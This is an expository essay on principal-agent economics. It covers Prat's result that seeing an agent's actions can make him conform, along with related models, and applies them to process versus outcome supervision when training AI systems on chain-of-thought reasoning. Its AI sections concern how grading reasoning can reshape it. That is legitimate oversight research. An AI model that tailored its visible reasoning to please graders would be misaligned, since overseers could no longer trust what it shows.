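# Transparency of Actions versus Consequences, and Process-Based Supervision of AI

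## Observing an agent's actions and observing their outcomes

In economics, a principal is a person who relies on an agent to make decisions for her. An investor who puts her savings into a mutual fund is a principal, and the manager who picks the fund's shares is her agent. She can judge him by his trades or by the return the fund then earns. Economists have found conditions under which she does better seeing only the return than seeing both. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice when they decide whether to score a system on the steps it takes or the result it reaches.

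The manager knows something that she does not. For example, he may have read a company's accounts and think its shares are cheap. Economists call this a private signal, meaning information about the right decision that the agent has and the principal lacks. The manager also has career concerns. Investors move their money to managers they think are able, and rival firms try to hire those managers, so looking able benefits him beyond this year's pay.

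Fund investors have seen little of what their managers do. When Prat wrote *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), American funds had to disclose their holdings every six months, and a manager could tidy up the portfolio just before the reporting date and undo the changes just after. The industry resisted more frequent disclosure on the internet, though it would have cost almost nothing. Competitors might copy disclosed trades, but the proposed reform allowed a delay, usually of sixty days, which was generally thought long enough to prevent copying. This raises the possibility that secrecy benefits investors even when there are no competitors to copy the trades.

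### The case for seeing everything

The standard result in economics supports the opposite conclusion. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) considers an agent who chooses how hard to work. His effort and luck together produce a payoff, x. He and the principal both see the payoff, but only he sees his effort. He dislikes both effort and risk. Before he starts, the principal offers him a contract, s(x), which sets his pay for every possible payoff. A flat wage would spare him all risk but give him no reason to work. A share of the payoff would give him a reason to work but also expose him to risk, for which the principal would have to compensate him. Economists call this the problem of moral hazard.

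The solution is easiest to read in the version that Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gave for an agent who can only work hard (H) or slack (L). The best contract that gets him to work hard satisfies, at every payoff x,

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u is the agent's utility from money, and f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probability densities of the payoff under hard work and under slacking. The positive constant λ reflects what it takes to make him accept the job, and the positive constant μ reflects what it takes to make him work hard once he has it. Because he is risk-averse, the left-hand side rises with his pay. He therefore earns more at payoffs that are more likely under hard work and less at payoffs that are more likely under slacking. The principal pays as if she were inferring from x what he did. This is odd, because in the model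 she already knows that the contract she wrote will make him work hard.

Now suppose that she can also see a second signal, y, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved that y permits a contract which leaves both parties strictly better off if and only if it carries information about effort that x does not already carry. In symbols, with a for effort, y is worthless exactly when the joint density of the two signals factors as

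f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

so that effort enters only through x. The noisiness of y affects how much it is worth, but not whether it is worth anything, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. "Even the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides.

Holmström's own example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. In one numerical case, an owner who can tie pay only to running time gets half the effort she would get if she could observe effort directly. If a component outside the repairman's control can also cause a breakdown, an owner who can find out which part failed can write a better contract, with higher pay for the same running time when the fault was not his. In the lecture's example of a worthless signal, a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows. The size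 of the loss therefore adds no information about the precautions beyond the break-in itself, so the best insurance policy charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest.

Extra information can never hurt the principal in this setting, because she writes the contract beforehand and can always write one that ignores the signal. Sometimes she should ignore it, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to Holmström's prize, gives the example of a schoolteacher. A school can easily measure test scores but not pupils' curiosity, so if it pays for scores it gets teaching to the test, and a fixed salary may work better. The advice to link pay to every informative measure therefore holds only where effort has a single dimension. The school still loses nothing by looking at the scores, as long as they don't affect the teacher's pay.

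The positive half of the result has technical exceptions. Holmström noted that an informative signal may not help if the parties restrict themselves to simple contracts, such as linear ones. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* later showed that the principle may also fail where a mathematical shortcut in the original analysis is invalid. Neither exception makes information harmful to a principal who is free to leave it out of the contract.

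### When reputation takes the place of pay

That freedom is missing when the agent works for his reputation. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled a manager whose employer pays him in advance and cannot make the payment depend on results. His output each year is the sum of his talent, his effort and luck. Nobody knows his talent, including him, and employers use this year's output to judge it when they set next year's wage. So he works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so he fools no one, but he has to keep working hard because they would blame any shortfall on a lack of talent. In the simplest version, his effort declines over the years, as employers become surer of his talent and each new result changes their opinion less.

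Reputation can thus partly replace a bonus, but it can also distort a manager's decisions, as a second example in the same paper shows. A manager privately learns how likely a project is to succeed if he is talented, and he cannot prove what he has learned. The firm wants him to invest whenever that chance is better than even. But a failure would hurt his reputation, so he passes over projects that are only slightly better than even. The firm then expects any project he proposes to be a strong one, which makes a failure look worse, so he raises his standard again. In the only equilibrium, he never invests, even though he is not averse to risk itself.

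In the 1979 model, the principal fixes the rule for rewarding the agent in advance and can leave a signal out of it. In Prat's model, the agent's reward depends on the principal's opinion of him. An investor who has seen her manager's trades can hardly promise to judge him as though she had not, so we can no longer argue that the information can't hurt her because she could always ignore it. Prat looks for harm from transparency in relationships where the parties can sign only short-term contracts whose payments do not depend on what happens. He considers the absence of long-term contracts the crucial assumption, since career concerns can stay strong even when this year's pay depends on results.

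Prat distinguishes between action transparency, where the principal observes what the agent did, and consequence transparency, where the principal observes how the decision turned out. The principal may have one without the other, or get them at different times. For example, voters can read the provisions of a health reform as soon as it passes but may wait years to learn whether it worked.

Prat also separates two things the principal wants, discipline and sorting. Discipline means getting good decisions now, as when the fund manager buys the shares that his research favours. Sorting means learning which agents are able, so that the investor knows whether to keep the manager. In Prat's model, consequence transparency is beneficial, but action transparency can damage both discipline and sorting because it can push the agent to conform, acting as people expect an able agent to act, whatever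 his private signal indicates.

### Scoring an AI system on its steps or on its result

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes the system more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that scored well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats it as a framework for making a sequence of decisions when consequences arrive late and information is limited, which is similar to the fund manager's situation. The grader is the person or model whose score becomes the reward. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a grader can read the reasoning as well as the answer.

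In outcome supervision, the grader scores only the final result, such as whether a mathematics answer is right or a program passes its tests, while in process supervision the grader scores the individual steps. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small language models doing mathematics, most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks uses outcome rewards alone. The usual argument for scoring steps is that a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and that a single score at the end gives little idea of where a long attempt went wrong.

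Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives exact definitions. Let τ be the whole record of an attempt with H steps, let R be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let each step have a label r that is 1 if the step is valid and 0 if it is not. For each attempt, the training data then contain

- under outcome supervision: (τ, R)
- under process supervision: (τ, r₀, r₁, …, r_{H−1}, R)

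As a compromise, a developer can label only every k-th step. How the step scores are combined also matters. One invalid step makes a whole proof invalid, so for proofs R is the product of the labels. A system that gets each of 100 steps right 99 per cent of the time averages 99 points out of 100 if the grader adds up the steps, but it produces a fully valid chain only about 37 per cent of the time. Training on the sum can therefore favour reasoning that is mostly correct but still fails.

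### Three meanings of "process-based"

Writers on AI use "process-based" for at least three practices, which carry different risks.

The narrowest form of process-based supervision scores each reasoning step as right or wrong, as in Emadi's definition. It presupposes that a step can be wrong by itself, which is true of a line of algebra but holds less well for much other work. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models to judge complete attempts, rewarding them only for the final verdict, and then measured how well the models located the first faulty step. Accuracy improved in mathematics. It also improved on records of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching or running software), but the gains were smaller and more uneven. The paper's explanation is that an agent can fail by omitting an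 action, gathering too little evidence or exploring to no purpose. In such cases there is often no clearly invalid step for a grader to mark.

With approval in advance, an overseer judges a proposed action before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the overseer's forecast of its value becomes the reward. Later results don't change that reward, so a product launch that the overseer approved keeps its reward even if it fails. The overseer has to forecast the launch's value because, unlike a step of algebra, it can't be checked against an answer key. Ought, an AI research organisation that argued in 2022 for supervising process, described a business adviser that a developer could train on either outcomes or human judgement. The first version learns from business returns and so comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The second learns to imitate decisions that look good in foresight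 to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help evaluate them. Ought's example uses imitation, but a trainer can turn the same judgement into a reward.

The last practice is to build a system out of sub-tasks that people can follow. Ought's main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one addresses the question and is a randomised trial or a review of such trials, discards those that don't, and summarises the rest. Developers can use human demonstrations or feedback to train a separate model for each sub-task. People then trust the answer because they understand how the sub-tasks fit together, much as engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

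A system can have separate parts without being process-based. MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of the game world. But training adjusts all three together to increase reward, so none of them has to be meaningful on its own. Even parts with clear roles can learn those roles from results, as in the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services. Ought places this picture midway between process and outcome.

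The literature mixes these meanings. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026), for example, counts task decomposition, intermediate oversight, and transparency with error correction as parts of process supervision. We can learn little about an overseer who has to guess whether a business plan is wise from evidence that step scores help in mathematics, where a checker can often determine whether a step is valid.

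### Seeing a step and rewarding it

Outcome supervision only loosely resembles the case of the investor who sees only returns. Under both of Emadi's definitions, the whole record of the attempt is visible, and outcome supervision lacks only the labels that mark each step as valid or not. A developer who uses it can read all of a model's written reasoning and search it for signs of trouble, but this reading doesn't change the model as long as the reward depends only on the answer.

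The fund manager works for the investor's good opinion, and once she sees his trades, she judges him by them. When an agent works for reputation, the principal therefore cannot observe an action without also rewarding or punishing it. An AI developer can, at least in principle, observe an action without rewarding or punishing it, much as a school can collect test scores and still pay its teachers a fixed salary.

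It takes some care to keep a reward for the answer from also depending on the reasoning. A grader who is meant to mark only the answer but can also see the reasoning may give a higher mark because the reasoning reads well. A developer can also influence the reasoning more slowly, even if no grader ever scores a step, by reading it, disliking it and changing the training until it reads better.

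## Prat's model: why a principal can gain by not seeing the action

In Prat's model, the agent chooses once between two options, and neither requires any effort. The principal therefore doesn't have to worry about laziness and only needs the agent to act on what he knows. Prat works out exactly when letting the principal see the agent's choice stops him from acting on that knowledge.

In a 2004 draft, Prat illustrates the model with a fund manager who must choose between blue chips (shares of large established companies) and shares of smaller technology firms. The technology shares do better in state 1, which has probability p, and the blue chips do better in state 0. The manager's action, a, is 1 if he buys technology shares and 0 if he buys blue chips. The outcome, u, is 1 if his action matches the state and 0 if it doesn't.

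Before he chooses, the manager receives a private signal, y, which is also 0 or 1. A good manager's signal is more accurate than a bad manager's, but nobody knows which kind he is, including him. He and the investor both start from the same probability, γ, that he is good. Write q_1g for the probability that a good manager receives signal 1 in state 1, q_0b for the probability that a bad manager receives signal 1 in state 0, and so on. Prat assumes that

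0 < q_0g < q_0b < q_1b < q_1g < 1

so a good manager receives signal 1 more often than a bad one when it is right, and less often when it is wrong. He also assumes that the signal is worth following. A manager of unknown ability who follows it is right more often than one who always bets on the likelier state.

Afterwards the investor forms a belief π, the probability that the manager is good given everything she has seen. The manager's payoff is π, and the investor's is u + v(π), where u covers discipline and v covers sorting. Because v is convex, the investor can only gain from knowing more about the manager once he has acted.

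If the investor could see the manager's signal directly, one of its two values would normally be better news about his ability than the other. Prat calls that value the smart one. Signal 1 is smart if and only if

(q_0b − q_0g)/(q_1g − q_1b) < p/(1 − p)

The numerator is the good manager's advantage over the bad one in state 0, and the denominator is his advantage in state 1. If the states are equally likely, the smart signal therefore points to the state where ability matters more. Technology could be the smart choice for a fund manager because the prospects of small technology firms are harder to judge. Prat's example shows that the smart signal need not be the more reliable one.

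### A worked example

Suppose that the states are equally likely and that the manager is equally likely to be good or bad. A good manager always recognises state 1 but can only guess in state 0. A bad manager guesses in both. In a 2002 version of the paper, Prat interprets state 0 as business as usual and state 1 as a structural change that only able people notice. There are then eight equally likely cases:

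| | State 1, signal 1 | State 1, signal 0 | State 0, signal 1 | State 0, signal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manager | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad manager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the five managers with signal 1 are good, compared with one of the three with signal 0, so signal 1 is the smart signal. But signal 0 is right more often (two times in three, against three in five for signal 1).

Now let the investor see both the trades and the return, and suppose that she expects the manager to follow his signal. She can work out the state from what she sees, so each column of the table gives her one belief:

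- He bought technology and technology did better: 2/3
- He bought technology and blue chips did better: 1/2
- He bought blue chips and technology did better: 0
- He bought blue chips and blue chips did better: 1/2

Whichever state occurs, buying technology leaves him looking at least as able as buying blue chips. Consider a manager who has received signal 0. He thinks that blue chips will do better with probability 2/3. If he buys them, he can expect a belief of

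1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

and if he buys technology he can expect

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

So he buys technology, though he thinks blue chips are twice as likely to do better. A manager with signal 1 buys technology too. The investor was wrong to expect managers to follow their signals, so her beliefs have to change.

Suppose that a fraction α of the managers with signal 0 pretend to have signal 1, while the rest follow their signal. The investor's belief after a successful bet on technology then falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + α), because more bad managers are making that bet, and her other three beliefs stay the same. A manager with signal 0 still gains 2/(9 + 3α) by pretending. This is positive for every α, so all of them would pretend.

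The remaining possibility is an equilibrium in which every manager makes the same choice whatever his signal. In equilibrium, the manager does the best he can given the investor's beliefs, and her beliefs fit what he does. If everyone buys technology, the return shows only which state occurred, which has nothing to do with ability. Her belief about the manager's ability stays at 1/2, and he is right half the time. He avoids switching to blue chips because she might take that unexpected choice as a sign of low ability.

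Conformity hurts the investor without benefiting the manager on average. The investor's beliefs must average out to the 1/2 she started with, so the manager's expected payoff is 1/2 in every equilibrium. Prat can therefore use the investor's payoff as a measure of total welfare.

Suppose the investor sees only the return, and again expects the manager to follow his signal. He is right in five of the eight cases and good in three of those five, so after a success she believes he is good with probability 3/5. He is wrong in three cases and good in one of them, so after a failure the probability is 1/3. Since success always makes him look better than failure, he wants to be right. With signal 0, he expects her belief to average 23/45 if he buys blue chips and 19/45 if he buys technology, so he follows his signal. He is now right 5/8 of the time, and the investor also learns something about his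 ability.

Prat gives the belief after failure as 2/5, but it should be 1/3. The beliefs after success and failure, weighted by how often each occurs, must average 1/2, and with 2/5 they average 21/40. The conclusion holds with either value, because success still looks better than failure.

The example also assumes that the investor cannot deduce the trades. Because the manager has only two investments to choose from, she could do so by comparing the fund's return with share prices. In the 2004 draft, Prat points out that real managers can combine hundreds of stocks, which makes such inference unrealistic.

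### When honesty survives being watched

If the principal sees only the outcome, there is an equilibrium in which the agent follows his signal for all values of the model's parameters (Prat's Proposition 1). As in the example, good agents succeed more often, so success raises the principal's belief that the agent is good, and the agent does best by maximising his chance of success.

When the principal also sees the action, the answer depends on how unevenly ability shows itself across the two states. Let Q₀ = γq_0g + (1 − γ)q_0b be the chance that an agent of unknown ability receives signal 1 in state 0, and let Q₁ = γq_1g + (1 − γ)q_1b be the same chance in state 1. According to Proposition 2, an honest equilibrium exists if and only if

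[p/(1 − p)] · Q₀/Q₁ ≤ (q_0b − q_0g)/(q_1g − q_1b) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] · (1 − Q₀)/(1 − Q₁)

This is condition (4) in the paper. The middle term is the good agent's advantage in state 0 divided by his advantage in state 1, the ratio used in the definition of a smart signal to determine which signal is better news about ability. The condition requires that neither signal be much better news than the other. If signal 1 is the smart one, only the left-hand inequality can fail. When it does, an agent with signal 0 gains more by appearing to have had signal 1 than he loses by being wrong more often.

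In the example, a good manager has no advantage in state 0, so the middle term is 0. The left-hand term is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which is greater than 0, so the condition fails.

Honesty returns if the good manager is also good enough at recognising state 0. Let e be the probability that he gets state 0 wrong, which was 1/2 in the original example, and leave everything else alone. The left-hand inequality becomes

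(1 + 2e)/3 ≤ 1 − 2e

which holds when e is at most 1/4. At exactly 1/4, a manager with signal 0 can expect a belief of 3/7 from either choice, so he is willing to follow his signal. If he buys blue chips and they do better, the investor now believes that he is good with probability 3/5, compared with 1/2 before. If he buys technology and it does worse, her belief falls to 1/3. An honest choice of blue chips now earns him some credit, and a bad bet on technology costs him some.

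The loss from watching begins abruptly. When e is 1/4, managers who follow their signals are right 11/16 of the time (about 69 per cent). When e is slightly higher, following their signals would make them right almost as often, but watching makes them ignore the signals, and their accuracy drops to 50 per cent. This happens even if the good manager recognises state 0 in 70 per cent of cases and state 1 in all of them.

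Condition (4) also implies that watching is safe whenever each kind of agent is equally accurate in both states. Let r be the average accuracy of an agent of unknown ability. The middle term is then 1, and the two inequalities reduce to r ≥ p and r ≥ 1 − p. Prat's assumption that the signal is worth following guarantees both. So in this model, watching an expert does harm only if ability affects accuracy more in one state than in the other.

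Proposition 2 also rules out partial honesty whenever full honesty is impossible, as in the example. Imitators make it harder for the principal to learn from the outcome of a smart-looking action. This reduces both the credit for success and the penalty for failure, but the penalty shrinks faster. So if the penalty is too small to keep agents honest when nobody else is pretending, it will also be too small when others are.

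Proposition 3 uses these results to show that the principal should see the action exactly when condition (4) holds. If it holds, revealing the action leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and gives her more information about his ability, so discipline stays the same and sorting improves. If it fails, revealing the action leads the agent to ignore his signal and choose the action that matches the more likely state, so both discipline and sorting get worse.

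Prat compares the best equilibrium when the action is hidden with the best equilibrium when it is revealed. Worse equilibria always exist. Even if condition (4) holds, all agents might make the same choice because the principal expects them to and they see no benefit in deviating. The propositions therefore describe the best the principal can achieve, and she may do worse.

### Seeing the action some of the time

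So far the principal has always seen the outcome, and has either always or never seen the action. Proposition 4 covers the cases in between. The principal sees the outcome with probability ρ_u and, independently, the action with probability ρ_a. When the agent chooses his action, he doesn't know what she will see. For each value of ρ_u, the agent can be honest in equilibrium as long as ρ_a is at or below a threshold, and that threshold never falls as ρ_u rises.

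The example gives exact thresholds. A manager with signal 0 compares buying blue chips with buying technology in three situations:

- If the investor sees only the outcome, he gains 23/45 − 19/45 = 4/45 by following his signal.
- If she sees both the action and the outcome, he gains 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9 by pretending to have signal 1.
- If she sees only the action, he gains 3/5 − 1/3 = 4/15 by pretending.

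If she sees neither, her belief doesn't change, so he has no reason to prefer either choice. He is honest when the expected gain from following his signal is at least as large as the expected gain from pretending:

(1 − ρ_a) · ρ_u · 4/45 ≥ ρ_a · [ρ_u · 2/9 + (1 − ρ_u) · 4/15]

Solving for ρ_a gives a threshold of 2ρ_u/(6 + ρ_u). If the investor always sees the outcome, she can look at the trades 2/7 of the time (about 29 per cent) before honesty fails. If she sees the outcome half the time, the limit falls to 2/13 (about 15 per cent). If she sees it one time in ten, the limit is about 3 per cent.

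The manager gains most from pretending when the investor sees his action but not the outcome, because then nothing can expose him. If she also sees the outcome, he risks a visible mistake. Only that risk keeps him from conforming, and it deters him only to the extent that she can see failures. If she never sees outcomes, the threshold is zero, and he pretends if there is any chance that she will see his trades. In the 2002 version, Prat shows that an investor who never sees outcomes is better off not seeing the trades either. If she sees neither, the manager's reputation can't change, so he has no reason to mislead her, and Prat assumes that he follows his signal.

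An investor who always sees returns therefore doesn't have to choose between full disclosure and full secrecy. She could inspect a random quarter of her managers' decisions and learn more about their ability without causing them to conform. This works only if the managers can't predict which decisions she will inspect and trust her not to inspect more.

Prat proved Proposition 4 only for equilibria in which the agent always follows his signal or always ignores it. He knew of no partly honest equilibria above the threshold but couldn't rule them out, so he drew conclusions from the proposition about discipline but not about sorting. He also derived from it the rule that institutions shouldn't reveal an action before its consequences are visible.

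### A promise the principal wants to break

Secrecy works only if the agent believes the principal will keep her promise not to look, and she has a reason to break it. Suppose the investor in the example promised not to look at the trades, and the manager believed her and followed his signal. Once the return is in, she can learn more by looking. If he succeeded, her belief is 3/5, and looking would change it to 2/3 if he bought technology or 1/2 if he bought blue chips. If he failed, her belief is 1/3, and looking would change it to 1/2 or 0.

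This could change her mind about whether to keep him. Suppose she could replace him with somebody who has a 55 per cent chance of being good. She would keep every successful manager if she didn't look, but after looking she would replace those who had succeeded with blue chips. He has already chosen his investment, so looking now can't affect that choice. But if he had expected her to look, he would have bought technology whatever his signal.

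In the 2002 version, Prat models the replacement explicitly, which makes it possible to estimate what a look is worth. After the first decision, a challenger appears whose chance of being good is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The principal learns this number and keeps whichever candidate is more likely to be good. If her belief about the incumbent is π, the person she ends up with is good with probability (1 + π²)/2. Averaged over the cases in the example, that probability is

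- 62.5 per cent if she has learned nothing about the incumbent
- 63.3 per cent if she has seen only the outcome of an honest decision
- 64.6 per cent if she has also looked at the action, having promised not to

Breaking the promise improves her next appointment by a little more than one percentage point. If the manager expects her to break it, the accuracy of the current decision falls by 12.5 points, from 62.5 to 50 per cent, and she learns nothing that would help with the next appointment.

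The investor is most tempted to look at the manager's action in cases where her promise not to look matters most. Compare the example with a second case in which the good manager's ability is more evenly spread. He is right 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 60 per cent of the time in state 0. The bad manager's signal still carries no information about the state, but it is now 1 six times in ten. An investor who sees only returns could not tell the two cases apart. In both, honest managers are right 62.5 per cent of the time on average, and her belief that the manager is good is 3/5 after success and 1/3 after failure. But in the second case condition (4) just holds, so managers stay honest even if she looks openly. She also gains much less from looking, which improves her next appointment by only about 0.2 points.

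The 2002 version proves this pattern in general. Prat keeps the priors, the good agent's overall accuracy and the frequency of each signal in each state fixed, and then makes the smart signal smarter. The principal gains more from seeing the action after an honest decision, and at some point condition (4) fails. Both effects occur because the action reveals more about the agent's ability, which makes the principal more eager to see it and the agent more eager to choose the action that makes him look able.

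The principal therefore needs a way to bind herself, such as an arrangement under which she never receives the information. Saying she doesn't intend to look isn't enough, because she and the agent both know she will want to.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Prat's model is deliberately small, and he tested several of its simplifications himself, mostly in the 2002 version.

Prat restricts the agent to two signals and two actions. The 2002 version allows any finite number of states, signals, actions and outcomes. Under two assumptions about the value of the signal, honesty is still easier to sustain when the principal sees more of the outcomes and fewer of the actions. But Prat could analyse only fully honest equilibria in this setting, so he could not determine when the principal is better off overall.

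One of Prat's examples has three equally likely states, each with a matching action. Ability strongly affects how often the agent receives each signal. As a result, the principal believes that an agent who chooses action 2 and fails has a 3/5 chance of being good, while one who chooses action 1 and succeeds has only a 1/2 chance. An agent whose signal favours action 1 would therefore rather fail with action 2 than succeed with action 1, so the threat of visible failure cannot keep him honest when the principal sees both the action and the outcome.

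Richer information may not lead to richer communication either. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who wants to appear well informed and whose advice the audience can compare with the true state. Even if the expert's signal can take many values, he effectively sends at most two messages. A model with two actions may therefore leave out less than it seems to.

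The assumption that the agent's payoff equals the principal's belief is more restrictive. It fits the story of the challenger, because an incumbent keeps his job with probability π when the principal's belief about him is π. It also fits a labour market in which firms bid for a worker and his wage rises in proportion to his expected ability. But a manager who keeps his job only if the belief exceeds a fixed standard has different incentives. Prat reports that hiding the action still favours honesty when the payoff is any non-decreasing function of the belief. His proof that seeing more outcomes favours honesty doesn't extend to that case, and he didn't know whether the result itself fails. In a related model, *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) finds that an expert's advice depends on how his payoff varies with his reputation. If it hardly varies, he gives more complex advice and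 accepts the risk of being wrong.

The assumption that the agent doesn't know his own ability matters more. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) describes it as the standard way to model experts who care about their reputation. A manager who knows he is good has more reason to trust his signal, and he can show his confidence by acting on it. Prat reworked the example for managers who know their ability perfectly, with the investor seeing both trades and returns. In one equilibrium, good managers follow their signals, while bad managers ignore theirs and buy technology about 92 per cent of the time.

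So few bad managers buy blue chips that when a manager buys them successfully, the investor believes the manager is good with probability 0.87. This is enough to keep good managers acting on their signals. Bad managers' signals were worthless, so the investor loses nothing when bad managers ignore them. Overall accuracy is 5/8, the same as when she couldn't see the trades. In this example, then, the whole loss of accuracy disappears when managers know for certain whether they are good.

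Prat also considered a manager who receives a hint about his own ability that is correct with probability k. If k is below √7 − 2, or about 0.65, no equilibrium with visible trades conveys any information. The original result still holds, so weak self-knowledge removes none of the harm from watching. How much harm watching does depends partly on how well experts know their own ability. Prat thought the extent of their self-knowledge was mostly an open question, though he noted evidence that people have some and also overrate themselves.

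Finally, in Prat's model, buying technology when blue chips do better is exactly as bad for the principal as the reverse. The agent's wish to be right therefore coincides with her interests, which is why showing her more outcomes can only help. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, found that this conclusion can fail when one mistake is much worse than the other. The principal may then want the agent to avoid the worse mistake even when the evidence slightly favors the action that risks it. An agent whose reputation depends on being right will act on the likelier state anyway, so letting the principal see the outcome can leave her worse off.

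## Other economic models: what makes observing actions help or harm

In Prat's model, the investor doubts only the manager's ability. Many principals doubt the agent's motives instead. A voter may accept that a politician understands a policy and still suspect that he wants something she doesn't. Watching his decisions may restrain him if he is biased, but it may also lead to pandering, where a politician keeps voters' good opinion by choosing the option they already favour, though he knows another would serve them better.

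### When the principal doubts the agent's motives

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, consider an official who chooses between two options once before an election and again after it. Voters think the popular option is right with probability p > 1/2, while the official knows which one is right. With probability π he shares the voters' aims. Otherwise he is biased and prefers whichever option is wrong for them. Getting his way in the first decision is worth 1 to him, and staying in office is worth δ. Before the election, voters learn with probability q whether his first decision was right. In the second decision, he does as he likes.

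Suppose voters never learn the result in time, so q is 0. If δ is greater than 1, every official picks the popular option. Even an aligned official who knows the unpopular option is right avoids it, because voters would think he was biased. If δ is less than 1, officials follow their own preferences. Voters then replace anyone who made the unpopular choice, since biased officials make it more often.

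Maskin and Tirole compare this politician with a judge, whom voters cannot remove. With q at 0, a politician whose choice was invisible would behave just like the judge, because nothing he did could affect the election. The model can therefore also tell us what seeing the choice is worth. Let p be 0.6 and π be 0.7. The expected number of right decisions, out of two, is then

| Value of office (δ) | Chance that voters learn the result in time (q) | Choice hidden | Choice seen |
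|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Seeing an official's choice helps voters remove some biased officials when officials care little about holding office. When officials care a lot about it and results come too late, voters who see the choice lose the benefit of the official's knowledge and learn nothing about his motives.

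In the third row, the 40 per cent chance of exposure is too small to deter a biased official from doing what he wants if the choice is hidden. If voters see the choice, a biased official whose preferred option is both unpopular and wrong has two reasons to avoid it, and in equilibrium he does so a third of the time. Aligned officials still choose correctly, because the chance that voters will learn they were right outweighs the appeal of the popular option. When q is 0.6, exposure is likely enough to make every official choose correctly, so letting voters see the choice adds nothing.

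These figures depend on how much officials want to stay in office. Full pandering is possible whenever δ(1 − 2q) is at least 1. It is therefore ruled out once voters' chance of learning the result exceeds 25 per cent if δ is 2, or 45 per cent if δ is 10.

Fox (2007), in *Government transparency and policymaking*, makes a similar case against openness. His lawmaker also knows more than the voter, who worries that the lawmaker is an ideologue. A lawmaker who cares enough about re-election may choose the right policy in private but a worse one in public, to look unbiased.

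It also matters how much voters can see of the consequences. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, an official spends money on interest groups to signal that he shares their concerns. This spending widens the deficit if voters cannot see its effect on the deficit, or if they already know how inclined he is to spend. If they don't know his inclination but can see the deficit, he may become more careful with money than an official who never faces re-election.

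Observation by a majority can also harm a minority. Maskin and Tirole also model officials who weigh the interests of both groups fairly. When such an official cares enough about staying in office, he sides with the majority even if he knows that the minority stands to lose far more. Closer observation by the majority doesn't fix this, because the majority would punish him for siding with the minority.

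### When the agent has to work for his information

In the models so far, the agent receives his information without effort. If he has to work to get it, being watched affects how much he learns as well as what he does with it.

In *The Politician and the Judge*, information changes an official's decision only when it shows that the unpopular option is right. If voters see the choice but not the result, a politician who acts on that information loses his job. Voters can't remove a judge, so he is more likely to investigate, while the politician would rather pay for an opinion poll. Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges or appointed bureaucrats should make highly technical decisions.

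Liu proposes a remedy in *Constraining to Motivate*. An official can keep the status quo or make a moderate or radical reform. Biased officials always want the status quo, and the principal sees only the policy. We can number the three policies 0, 1 and 3, and set the loss from a wrong policy to the square of its distance from the right one. We also assume that the moderate reform is right half the time, that each of the others is right a quarter of the time, and that holding office is worth 2.

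An aligned official who discovers that the status quo is right won't keep it, because he would look biased and lose an office worth 2, whereas a needless moderate reform lowers his payoff by only 1. Research therefore benefits him only when it reveals the need for a radical reform, so its value to him is ¼ × 2² = 1. If research costs more than 1, he makes the moderate reform without it. An official with no career to protect would do the research at any cost up to 1.25.

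Now suppose that the principal rules out the status quo. The moderate reform becomes the most conservative choice left, and biased officials always make it, so she has good reason to replace anyone who does. The official can no longer keep his job by making the moderate reform without doing research, so he is willing to pay up to 1.5 for research. The drawback is that nobody can keep the status quo when it is right. The remedy may also fail, because if research costs more than 1, there is another equilibrium in which every official makes the moderate reform and keeps his job.

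Watching the agent's actions can therefore encourage or discourage research. The agent will do more research if the choice that impresses the principal benefits only someone who has done the research, and less if he can make that choice equally well without it.

### When the agent also has to carry out the decision

An agent who chooses a policy often also has to implement it. In *Motivating Careerists*, Liu (2026) assumes that the principal always sees whether an official chose a reform or kept the status quo, and asks what else the principal should see. Only the official knows whether the reform is good. A bad reform always fails, and a good one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort.

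Suppose that half of all reforms are good, and that a successful reform is worth 1 to the principal and to an aligned official, while a failed one costs each of them 1. A biased official loses 1 from any reform. Seventy per cent of officials are aligned, an effort of e costs 4e², and office is worth 5. Liu's formulas then give

| What the principal sees | Who reforms | Effort if aligned | Effort if biased | Her payoff from policy | Chance that the next official is aligned |
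|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice | Everyone, even if the reform is bad | 0.25 if the reform is good, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.83 | 70% |
| The choice and the result | Everyone, if the reform is good | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 72.6% |
| The choice, the effort and the result | Aligned officials, if the reform is good | 1 | No reform | 0.35 | 80.5% |
| The same, in another equilibrium | Everyone, even if the reform is bad | From 0.25 to 1 | The same as aligned officials | −0.75 to 0 | 70% |

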